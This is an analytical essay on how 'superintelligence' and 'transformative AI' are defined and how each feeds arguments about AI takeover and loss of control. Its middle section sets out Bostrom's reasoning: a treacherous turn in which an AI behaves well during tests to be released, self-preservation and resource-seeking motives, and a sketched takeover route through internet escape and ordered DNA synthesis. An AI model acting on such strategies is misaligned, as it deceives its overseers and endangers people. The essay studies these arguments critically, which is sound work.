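# Transformative AI as a Replacement for Superintelligence in Arguments about AI Risk

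## What do "superintelligence" and "transformative AI" mean?

Superintelligence and transformative AI are two terms for the kind of artificial intelligence that people argue could end in catastrophe. The first describes how well a system thinks, while the second describes AI's effect on the world, whatever the system behind it is like. Early arguments for catastrophe started from superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human's, and ended in either takeover (AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against its will) or irreversible loss of control (people becoming permanently unable to correct or replace the AI systems that decide their future). From 2016, many writers on AI risk started from transformative AI instead. Whether the old conclusions still follow depends on what each term means, and people have used both loosely.

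### Superintelligence and its three forms

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and counts social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as scientific creativity. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as any intellect that far surpasses human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The 1998 paper leaves open whether a superintelligence is a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and whether it is conscious. Neither definition specifies how the system became so capable, what goals it has, or whether anyone has put it to use.

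The most important words in the definition are "virtually all". A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone alive, but people don't worry about it. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the term "savant" for a system that greatly exceeds humans in only one or a few domains, and gives as examples the calculator and a program that predicts how proteins fold.

Bostrom's book splits superintelligence into three forms. One is speed superintelligence, a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) repeats his example of an emulation, which is a human brain copied into software. At ten thousand times human speed, the emulation would see a dropped teacup take hours to reach the carpet. At a million times the speed of the original brain, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

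Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Bostrom's definition, quoted in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), requires the group's performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip "that of any current cognitive system". This is demanding because a big company or a scientific field is arguably a cognitive system already. In 1998 Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, because they aren't intellects and they do many things worse than one brain. For example, you can't have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. Collectives are good at work that splits into parallel parts. *Superintelligence 5*, a chapter guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, uses finding a fact on the internet as an example of a task they do poorly. Ten people searching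 side by side find the fact only a bit sooner than one person would, whereas one person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. The usual analogy is the gap between humans and other animals, since a chimpanzee could not do algebra even if it had more time. Because this kind of superintelligence does not depend on greater speed, *Building Safer AGI* concludes that an AI whose hardware is slowed to human speed may still be superintelligent.

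Bostrom thought the forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly but share the same "indirect reach", since any one of them could eventually build the others. That seems right for a system with the time and resources to do AI research. But it is not a strong reason to treat the forms as interchangeable, because a great deal can depend on what a system can do in the short term.

Recent usage sets a higher standard. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), reserves "artificial superintelligence" for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything. The AI must reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. One such superintelligence may consist of millions of running copies. Because this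 definition compares the AI with a whole research field rather than with human minds, as Bostrom's general definition does, a system could comfortably meet Bostrom's 2014 standard without meeting this one.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

Holden Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced "transformative AI" while he led the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, which was about to make AI risk a priority and needed a term tied to importance. He gave two definitions. The rough one covers any AI that "precipitates a transition" on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. Under the detailed one, AI is transformative if it fits at least one of these descriptions:

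1. AI systems that could do everything human scientists need to do, without human help, to develop some other technology (or set of technologies), where that technology ends up with wide credit as the most significant driver of a transition on the scale of those revolutions.
2. AI systems that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of total world wages, or both.
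3. Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre that becomes advanced enough to be the most significant driver of such a transition itself.

The list mixes capability-defined milestones, which are stages of AI identified by what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, with impact-defined milestones, which are stages identified by their effects on the world. The clause about jobs is a capability test, so a laboratory could in principle run it on a system that has never been released. The clause about surveillance and weapons is an impact test, and nobody can confirm that it has been met until a transition is under way.

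The clause about science mixes two standards. It requires only that the AI be able to do the work, and Karnofsky notes that such systems might in fact work with human scientists and go faster that way. But it requires that the technology actually matter in history. Read literally, the clause counts an AI as transformative if it could have invented a technology that goes on to transform the world, even if people invented it, but excludes the same AI if the technology flops. Surely no one intended this result, which comes from applying both standards in one sentence.

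Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other. Suppose an AI could do most jobs at the same cost as human workers, but every government banned it from the labour market. It would meet the detailed definition but not the rough one, because it would not transform the economy. Another AI might be unable to run a research programme alone, yet make human researchers so productive that the economy changes as much as it did after 1800. It would meet the rough definition but not the detailed one. Karnofsky expected that anything meeting the detailed definition would "quite likely" meet the rough one too, which is a forecast about what people will do with capable AI.

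Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because business talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" sounds similar but typically means something much smaller. To convey the scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change after the industrial revolution dwarfs the effects of the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and both world wars. He added that the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when most of it still lay ahead, and that AI's impact might likewise be "locked in" well before it shows. The world could therefore pass an impact-defined milestone years before anyone could measure the impact.

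Neither definition covers danger, the AI's goals, or who is in charge after the transition. Karnofsky left the risks for a later post.

### AGI, high-level machine intelligence and human-level AI

Several older terms fall between these two. "Artificial general intelligence", or AGI, is a machine that could do any intellectual task a human can, according to the Wikipedia definition that Karnofsky quoted in 2016. "High-level machine intelligence" comes from surveys of AI researchers. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, it means a system that matches or beats a typical person at most human professions.

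"Human-level AI" is the vaguest of these terms. The *Superintelligence Reading Group* guide distinguishes a machine that matches a human at any price from one that does so at a human's price. An AI that matched a good lawyer but cost a million dollars an hour would meet only the first definition, and no lawyer would lose work to it. For testing arguments about risk, the useful definition is a strict one: AI that does roughly the intellectual work a skilled person can do from a computer, and no better. Without that upper limit, the term would also cover superhuman AI. Real systems probably won't stay within the limit. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are.

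The term "AGI" has been used for very different levels of capability. Genewein and colleagues set it at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) sets it far higher. It argues that humans are not fully general, so AGI must exceed them, and that since an AGI could achieve all three of Bostrom's forms of superintelligence, AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. Readers learn little from a prediction that "AGI" will arrive in a given year unless they know which definition the author meant.

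| Term | What is measured | Whose definition | Is deployment required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Performance far above humans in virtually all domains | Bostrom | No |
| AGI | Any intellectual task a human can do, or median human performance on most cognitive tasks | Wikipedia in 2016; Genewein and colleagues | No |
| High-level machine intelligence | Most professions, at least as well as a typical human | Müller and Bostrom's survey | No |
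| Human-level AI | The computer-based intellectual work of a skilled person | No agreed author | No |
| Transformative AI, detailed | Science, jobs, or AI-centred technology | Karnofsky | Not for jobs; yes for AI-centred technology; for science, only the resulting technology |
| Transformative AI, rough | A historic transition | Karnofsky | Yes, the AI has to act on the world |

Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be, for the most part, a less restrictive term than "superintelligence", "AGI" or "high-level machine intelligence". He thought that anything meeting the definition of one of those terms would likely also meet the jobs clause of his, and that AI could also transform the world by being very good in just a few domains.

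Small differences in wording affect forecasts. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes a 2016 survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 45 years until even odds of high-level machine intelligence. For a question about AI outperforming humans at all jobs, worded to be logically equivalent, their median estimate was 120 years.

### How loose "transformative" became

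Within three years of Karnofsky's post, the term had several meanings. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2022) lists four definitions, starting with Karnofsky's. Dafoe (2018) defined it as "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", but did not say what makes a change radical. Horowitz (2018) used it for AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which covers a very wide range of systems. Zhang and Dafoe (2019) used it for systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". This last definition has a historical benchmark, as Karnofsky's does, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone still found it unclear what would count as comparable.

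The four definitions also conflict. A superintelligence that remade the world would be the clearest possible case of transformative AI under Karnofsky's definition but would not count under Horowitz's. Dafoe's "could" and Zhang and Dafoe's "may" include systems that have changed nothing so far, while Karnofsky's "precipitates" excludes them.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues added another version, AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and conceded that the field had no consensus on the threshold. Then they kept the phrase out of their own questionnaire. They asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems could do given percentages of the tasks that humans are paid to do. For even odds of half the tasks the median answer was 10 years, and for 99% of them it was 50. Where one draws the line for "transformative" therefore moved the expected date by four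 decades. (Superintelligence fared no better in that paper: a footnote credits Bostrom with defining it as self-improving high-level machine intelligence, which isn't his definition.)

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone proposed fixing the term "transformative AI" by splitting it into three levels. All three involve "practically irreversible change", which no motivated group could undo with the will, knowledge and resources it has. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI could change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Only this top level corresponds to Karnofsky's rough definition, so an AI as important as electricity would be transformative by their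 definition but not by his.

Their "irreversible" is easy to misread in a debate about losing control, because a change can be irreversible in their sense without humanity giving up control of its future. The adoption of electricity is an example, since removing it from modern society would very likely kill a great many people.

### Four imagined systems

Four hypothetical cases show how the definitions apply. A "narrow science engine" can do every part of the research in one field, such as the chemistry of materials, but is useless at everything else. Laboratories are using it. A "mass surveillance system" reads every camera feed and message in a country, and the government relies on it daily. The "million clerks" are a million copies of one AI with the mental abilities of an average office clerk, all employed at a clerk's wage. An "unreleased genius" is a single system that is much better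 than the best human thinkers in practically every field. It is finished, but it sits unused on its developer's servers.

| System | Superintelligence | AGI or high-level machine intelligence | Transformative AI, rough | Transformative AI, detailed | Level in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow science engine | No | No | If its discoveries remake the world | Same condition, under the science clause | Up to radical |
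| Mass surveillance system | No | No | Only if the transition is vast | Same condition, under the AI-technology clause | Narrow |
| A million clerks | No | AGI by the median-human standard; otherwise doubtful | Probably not | Depends on the tasks, not the headcount | Unclear |
| Unreleased genius | Yes | Yes | Not while unused | Yes, if cheap enough to run | Radical |

The science engine best justifies having a second term, "transformative AI". It is a savant, and Genewein and colleagues explicitly exclude savants such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure program, from superintelligence. If the science engine's discoveries change civilisation as much as steam power did, calling it "merely narrow" overlooks its most important property, the size of its effects.

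Whether AI surveillance counts as transformative depends on its political effects. Karnofsky included a major advance in surveillance among his examples, but said that whether it counts would depend on what happened as a result. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone classify it as narrowly transformative, though they allow that it might belong at a higher level if it led to lasting authoritarian rule.

A million AI copies of an average clerk, working at human speed, would not be a collective superintelligence. Some human employers already have more staff than that, so the copies would hardly outstrip every current cognitive system. They might if they ran a thousand times faster or were organised far better than any human office, but because of their speed or organisation rather than their number. Karnofsky's jobs clause doesn't depend on the number of copies at all. A single copy meets it if it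 is cheap and an average clerk's abilities are enough for the tasks behind half the world's wages. If those abilities aren't enough, adding copies doesn't help.

The definitions disagree most about the unreleased genius. It is a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition from the day its training ends. It also meets the jobs clause, unless it costs far more to run than people cost to hire, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scheme puts it at the top because they count potential. If it only equalled the best specialist in each field, Genewein and colleagues would place it somewhere between AGI and superintelligence. By the rough definition of transformative AI, however, the genius does not qualify until it acts on the world or someone uses it, even though it is the only one of the four systems that resembles the machine in the early arguments for catastrophe.

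## What did superintelligence do in the original takeover argument?

The fear that thinking machines might take control is about as old as the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take over. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) described how this might happen. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how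 to keep it under control".

The later argument is mostly about that proviso. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, treated Good's explosion as the source of the danger, and gave their institute the aim of reducing the risk of a catastrophe from it. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, combined the explosion with claims about what an AI would want and whether anyone could stop it. He sums up his case in three points, and Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), a philosophy blog, also reconstructs it as three theses. Those points depend on several others, and the whole chain has seven steps:

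1. **Orthogonality.** Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent AI need not want what people want.
2. **Instrumental convergence.** Most final goals would give an AI reason to protect itself and to seek resources and power.
3. **Discontinuity.** Soon after AI reaches roughly human level, one system jumps far beyond it.
4. **Decisive strategic advantage.** That system is so far ahead that it can dominate everyone else.
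5. **Treacherous turn.** Until it is strong enough to win, it behaves well whatever its goals are, so tests don't expose it.
6. **No second attempt.** Once it is dominant, nobody can correct or replace it.
7. **Catastrophe.** The likely result is human extinction, or a future that people permanently have no say in.

Bostrom states the conclusion cautiously, calling existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome", meaning that it could well happen unless people make a special effort to prevent it.

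Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only that an AI be much better than any person. Some of the seven steps also require the AI to be far ahead of every other AI, and some require neither.

### What the AI would want

The orthogonality thesis requires neither kind of superiority, because it is a claim about possible minds at every level of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system with that skill could use it to cure diseases or to count the grains of sand on a beach.

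This shows only that a superintelligence with a worthless goal is possible. To argue that one is likely, Bostrom adds that simple goals are easier to build in. It is easy to write a program that checks how many digits of pi it has stored, but very hard to write one that reliably measures human flourishing. A developer in a hurry would therefore tend to choose the simple goal. The argument depends heavily on this claim, which is a forecast about engineering. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report Ben Goertzel's objection that the goals that matter are the ones future systems actually develop, which human intentions and training will constrain.

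Bales and colleagues also discuss Müller and Cannon, who accept that skill at planning is orthogonal to goals. But Müller and Cannon argue that only an AI able to reflect on its own goals would threaten humanity, and that such an AI would move towards ethical coherence. Bales and colleagues reply that people have often threatened large parts of humanity without examining their own goals in this way. That seems a good reply, since those people could certainly reflect.

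Instrumental convergence is the idea that some means are useful for most goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming smarter, getting better technology and getting more resources. Even a modest goal can give an AI reason to keep acquiring resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then use extra resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as it had no better use for them.

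An AI doesn't have to be superhuman to have such reasons, although a smarter one is more likely to notice them. How far it would act on them depends on its rivals. Bostrom concedes that an agent competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to expand. The version of the argument in which an AI takes everything therefore assumes that the AI is far more powerful than its rivals.

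Becoming smarter is the most disputed item on the list. Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design a better one to replace it, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Peter Salib, whose argument Bales and colleagues summarise, thinks self-improvement has the same problem, because an AI may be unable to control the goals of its improved version. If he is right, an AI might decline to start an intelligence explosion, although its developers could still start one.

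### Why one AI would end up far ahead

Odd goals matter little in a weak system, because people can control it. Discontinuity is the step that turns a system with odd goals into a threat, and Bostrom supports it with a simple equation:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O ("optimisation power") is the skilled effort that goes into improving it, and R ("recalcitrance") is how hard the system is to improve. At first human engineers supply most of the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI begins to contribute more than everyone else combined, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. If the AI supplies all the effort, so that O equals I, and recalcitrance stays fixed at k, then dI/dt = I/k and intelligence grows exponentially.

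If recalcitrance falls as the system improves, growth is even faster. In Bostrom's example, outside effort doubles a system's capability every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and within 17.9 months of the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable.

He had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance around human level. Developers could buy more computers and run more copies. An AI that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but at machine speed, could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks. (An AI that had already done this reading on its way to human level, as today's language models have, would not get that gain.) He also agreed with Yudkowsky that the differences between human minds are trivial compared with the gap between any human and a superintelligence. On this view, an AI would take much longer to reach the level of a dull person than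 to go from there to well past Einstein.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, replied that recalcitrance might rise with intelligence, because a system makes the easy improvements first. If effort and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, growth approaches a steady rate instead of exploding. Bostrom had discussed rising recalcitrance, though Benthall says he never mentions it, and had argued that a moderate rise would not prevent a fast takeoff if effort grew quickly enough. Bostrom also allowed that takeoff might be slow, taking years or decades, but thought a faster one more likely. Nobody had the data to settle how recalcitrance changes with intelligence.

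Before the jump, the AI is at about human level and has no great lead over other AIs. The jump makes it superior to both humans and other AIs.

A faster jump to superintelligence gives the first AI a larger lead over other AIs. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the atomic bomb and the first satellites, and found that the runner-up trailed by between one and 60 months. If the jump takes days, a one-month lead is enough for the leader to finish before anyone else starts.

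A longer takeoff can have the same result. Suppose it takes a year to go from human level to strong superintelligence, with the crossover at nine months, and one project starts six months ahead of its nearest rival. The leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. But Bostrom expected that if takeoff lasted decades, several projects would go through it together, with none far enough ahead to dominate.

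A decisive strategic advantage requires superiority over both people and other AIs. If two superintelligences arrived together, each would be vastly better than any person but neither could dominate the other. Good had hoped people would arrange for a single machine, under the control of the United Nations, so that rival machines would not come into conflict. Bostrom expected a fast takeoff to produce a single dominant machine whether or not anyone consented.

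The winner might not use its advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. But Bostrom thought an AI would have fewer reasons to hold back. An AI might stake everything it has on an even chance of doubling it, a bet most people would refuse. A single unified AI also wouldn't have to worry about betrayal, as human conspirators do. And with a large enough technological lead, it might be able to conquer the world with very little loss.

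### Why nobody would catch it in time

Bostrom argues that we can't rely on testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well, because an AI with bad goals would also have reason to behave well during the test to get released. It would show its real goals only when resistance had become useless.

He describes how a careful society might still fall for this. Over a few decades, driverless trucks crash and military drones kill civilians. Accidents become rarer as engineers make the systems smarter, so everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. The pattern holds for every system they have seen, but it fails with the first one intelligent enough to deceive them.

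A treacherous turn can begin without a plan to deceive. Suppose an AI's goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for years the best way it knows to do that is to be helpful. Then it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. If it is not yet strong enough to get away with that, it has a reason to keep quiet about the idea.

To hide a goal, the AI must be skilled enough to fool the testers, who may be inspecting its internal workings, but it doesn't have to be better than people at everything. Winning after the turn is much harder and requires both kinds of superiority, because the AI must defeat people along with any other AIs they can call on.

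The claim that there is no second attempt also depends on superintelligence. Engineers normally learn from failure, but Bostrom points out that an existential catastrophe removes the chance to try again, so there can be at most one such failure. An AI can prevent every later repair only if it is stronger than everyone who might attempt one.

Discontinuity supports the claims that there would be a single winner, that its concealment would succeed, and that trial and error would fail. If AI instead improved gradually over thirty years in many laboratories, the leader would always have close competitors. Some systems would have a motive to deceive before they were good at it, so their overseers would catch clumsy lies and learn what to look for. Other systems would do serious but limited damage, and people would repair them and build the next ones differently. A jump that took days would leave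 no time for competitors to catch up or for people to study and correct early failures.

Given these steps, the dominant AI needs no further superiority to cause a catastrophe. It would have reason to harm people even if it did not hate them, because they are made of useful matter, depend on resources it could use for something else, and might try to switch it off.

### Cognitive superpowers

Bostrom's explanation of how the AI would win is mainly a list of abilities. He names six tasks that matter in a struggle for power: improving intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, researching technology and doing economically valuable work. A system that excels enough at one of these has a "cognitive superpower", and a full superintelligence has all six. An AI that starts with only the power to improve intelligence can use it to gain the other five.

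He does sketch a takeover, in which the AI conceals its progress, talks or hacks its way onto the internet, obtains money, and finds people to do physical work for it. In a version he takes from Yudkowsky, it emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials they send back. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones.

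Bostrom calls such details "unknowable" and offers them only as illustrations. A superintelligence would probably find a better plan than any person could, so a plan devised by a person shows only the least it could do. Proving that the vials would not work would therefore not refute his argument. Similarly, anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner at chess without predicting the moves.

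This reasoning is sound if the gap in ability is as large as Bostrom supposes. But his definitions of the superpowers come close to assuming the result. His table lists "overcome intelligent opposition" as one use of the strategic superpower, so an AI that has it will by definition tend to beat its opponents. Whether any AI would have it remains open. Betz's (2017) map of the book's central argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, sensibly lists the AI's power to bring all earthly resources under its control as a separate premise.

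The superpowers also combine the two kinds of superiority. For example, Bostrom says an AI has the technology superpower only if its ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can have it at a time. If a second, equally capable AI appeared, the first would lose its superpower without becoming any less intelligent. Bales and colleagues suggest "supercapability" as a better word than superintelligence, because skill at the tasks that bring power is what matters.

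### What the shortcut cost

Because of the superpowers, Bostrom did not have to specify a plan of attack, a design for the machine or a date to argue that an AI could take over. But his conclusion depended on an ability that no one had observed, as he openly acknowledged. He thought superintelligence was "somewhat likely" to arrive this century, and said his argument did not require a breakthrough to be near.

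Researchers also could not measure progress towards superintelligence. Bostrom remarks that even if people learned that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, they would have no idea what it could do. Benthall notes that the growth equation has no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. Without them, researchers could not calculate how far any real system was from the crossover.

Evidence from existing systems was of little help either. Bad behaviour by an AI would be a warning, but the possibility of a treacherous turn meant that good behaviour was no reassurance. A sceptic in 2014 could not rebut the argument by pointing to twenty years of safe and useful AI, because Bostrom predicted such a record before the disaster. Bostrom may have been right, but this left the two sides with very little to test. He expected intelligence agencies to start watching AI projects once respected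 scientists believed superintelligence was close, but those scientists had no agreed way to measure how close it was.

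## Why did risk writers turn to milestones defined by impact?

In 2014 the case for AI catastrophe depended on superintelligence, and a funder could not easily budget for a machine whose arrival nobody could measure or date. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to weigh AI risk against other causes, so Karnofsky began by asking how many people AI would affect and how deeply, which a funder can ask about any cause.

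### A term for ranking causes

Open Philanthropy was willing to fund projects that were unlikely to succeed if their potential impact was large enough, so Karnofsky wanted to know the greatest impact AI could have. The organisation had discussed US policy changes worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but he thought a larger scale was appropriate for AI. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the most important developments in history. He judged that AI might match their impact and expected that most other causes could not.

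He also wanted the term to cover AI with only a few strong abilities, such as proposing hypotheses and designing experiments, because the risks and benefits of such AI might differ from those of a superintelligence and still deserve a funder's attention. The broader term let him count many routes to the same result when he estimated dates, including ones that don't involve copying most of what a human brain does.

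The effect on dates follows partly from logic. If several kinds of AI would each qualify, the chance that at least one arrives by a given year is at least as high as the chance for the most likely one. Karnofsky applied this to Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky considered high-level machine intelligence mostly a stricter concept than transformative AI, so transformative AI should be at least about as likely by those dates.

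He had little faith in such surveys because he thought people answered them without much thought. He gave more weight to long discussions with Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three AI researchers who were also his friends. He estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, though he was highly confident only that a thorough investigation would put the figure at 1% or more. Much of his evidence came from private conversations, and he admitted he did not expect the post to be very convincing.

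Karnofsky left the risks for a later post, so it would be unfair to fault his definition for lacking a theory of takeover. The problem arises when someone uses the definition to argue about takeover without supplying that theory from another source.

### Doubts about the sudden jump

Meanwhile, other writers were attacking discontinuity, the step that Bostrom's argument depended on. The economist Robin Hanson had already debated it with Yudkowsky in 2008, but he expected the first human-level AIs to be software copies of human brains, and his case became less relevant as machine learning advanced faster than brain emulation. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then took over the gradualist side of the debate. His 2018 post "Takeoff Speeds" revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones.

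AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports that, in other technologies, single advances worth more than about ten years of earlier progress seem to be rare. The group also considered reasons why AI might be an exception, and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so". This base rate is decent evidence about what to expect by default, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that might one day do its own research, which technologies such as solar panels could not do.

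Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, noted that people had argued at length about the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence, but had mostly taken the sudden arrival of human-level AI for granted. In an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), he discussed the "brain in the box" scenario, a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky, in which AI remains narrow and fairly unimportant for years. Then, within perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as smart as a person in most respects. In *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020), Garfinkel called this arrival "sudden emergence" and the jump to superintelligence "explosive aftermath", and pointed out that either could happen without the other.

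Garfinkel's main alternative was "smooth expansion", in which AI systems can do more of the tasks that people do each year and individual systems become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it already beats people at most tasks, and many other capable systems exist. People can extrapolate from such a trend and prepare. They also see small failures before large ones. His example of a small failure was a simulated robot hand that learned to place itself between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be handling the object.

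The robot hand is good evidence that training can produce false appearances and that people sometimes catch them, but poor evidence that they will fix the cause. A reader who replied to an article on this debate pointed out that early AI systems may be visibly misaligned and hard to correct, yet still useful enough to keep. Garfinkel did not claim that warning is always enough, and he cited climate change as a problem that people saw coming and still handled badly. He also said that his mind might be changed by a careful argument that AI development resembles human evolution, in which relatively few generations separate an ape with crude tools from a species that went to the moon.

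Another reason not to take too much comfort from smooth progress is that it could still leave people very little time. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. Suppose AI capability, on some agreed measure, doubled every month. A graph of it would show no break, but if a government took a year to draft and pass a law, AI would be about 4,000 times as capable at the end of that year as at the start.

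### Superintelligence without a superintelligent agent

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued against the assumption that very capable AI would be a single agent with its own goals, and proposed a model called "comprehensive AI services". His slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, start from the ordinary facts that AI systems come from research and development and that they perform tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI can gradually automate it. Automating AI research makes AI technology improve faster, which allows more automation. This process leads to a set of services that can do practically any task, including developing new services on demand.

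This model includes a kind of intelligence explosion, but it doesn't require any program to rewrite itself or have goals beyond its task. *Book Review Reframing Superintelligence* illustrates this with a future version of Google Translate that might know hundreds of languages and handle multilingual puns better than any human translator. It would still be a translation app, with no desire to take over the world or even to get better at translating.

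Drexler did not think such a world would be safe. He warned that AI services could empower bad actors, supply addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build. But he expected that people would already have superintelligent-level services to help them deal with those agents. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) called his ideas important but was sceptical of many of his conclusions. Drexler's case relied partly on specialised systems outperforming general ones. That part has held up poorly, since developers have built single models that translate, write code and answer medical questions, though companies still sell those models as services.

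Drexler still used the word "superintelligent" constantly. He contributed to the change of terms indirectly, by giving people a way to discuss AI with enormous effects on the world without first deciding what its goals were.

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, published in May 2019, Adamczewski recorded that Christiano and Katja Grace had dropped Bostrom's discontinuous jump but still treated misaligned goals as the source of danger, arguing that human values could gradually lose their influence. Other writers had moved away from both ideas and worried instead that people would misuse AI, that it would make war between great powers more likely, or that competition would erode human values.

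Adamczewski found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the older ones. He also thought that the harms unrelated to misalignment were rarely existential in scale, and that Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether to call the outcome they described an "existential risk". So people who no longer assumed a discontinuity had an easier premise to defend, but many of them were arguing for a different conclusion.

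### Putting a date on the milestone

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*. According to Open Philanthropy's 2024 guide to its staff's writings, she wanted to know when AI could automate the hardest and most impactful tasks that people do. She estimated how much computing it might take to train such a model, then considered how better algorithms, cheaper computing and larger budgets would affect when a company or government could afford to train one.

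The basic reasoning fits in one line. Training becomes affordable in the first year t for which

C(t) × p(t) ≤ B(t)

where C is the amount of computing required, p is the price of a unit of computing, and B is the largest sum anyone will spend. Take some invented numbers. Training would cost $64 billion today, and the largest budget is $1 billion. Every two years better algorithms halve C, cheaper chips halve p, and investors double B. After two years the cost is $16 billion and the budget $2 billion. After four years both are $4 billion, and someone can train the model. If algorithms stopped improving, it would take six years.

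The example also shows why a forecaster might accept a very rough estimate of C. The gap between cost and budget shrinks eightfold every two years, so if the true requirement were a thousand times higher, the date would be less than seven years later, provided the trends lasted that long.

Forecasters need a target for this method, and Cotra's suits it better than superintelligence would. Human brains already do the tasks she has in mind, so they offer a rough guide to the computing required, while nobody has a working superintelligence to measure. Joe Carlsmith, also at Open Philanthropy, estimated the brain's computing power by four methods in the same year. The need for a target is a good reason for the change of terms, and Karnofsky had partly stated it in 2016, when he said he wanted to help people imagine how they might judge whether transformative AI had arrived.

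But the method gives the date of a capability, and the impact could come years later. A reader who sees a date for "transformative AI" may naturally take it for the date of the transformation.

Karnofsky next used a narrower definition in a 2021 series of posts, which argued that this could be the most important century in human history because AI could dramatically speed up science and technology. He called this kind of AI PASTA, a "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". He developed the idea from the science clause of his 2016 definition and left out the clauses about jobs and surveillance. The choice makes sense for someone interested in the largest effects, since an AI that replaced most office workers would make the economy richer, but one that replaced researchers could speed up every other technology, including AI.

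However, it is hard to say when PASTA would arrive. Garfinkel had remarked a year earlier that applied science consists of many tasks. Making a better computer chip involves designing it, deciding how to build the factory, finding materials and much else. If AI takes over those tasks a few at a time, automated science won't begin in any particular year.

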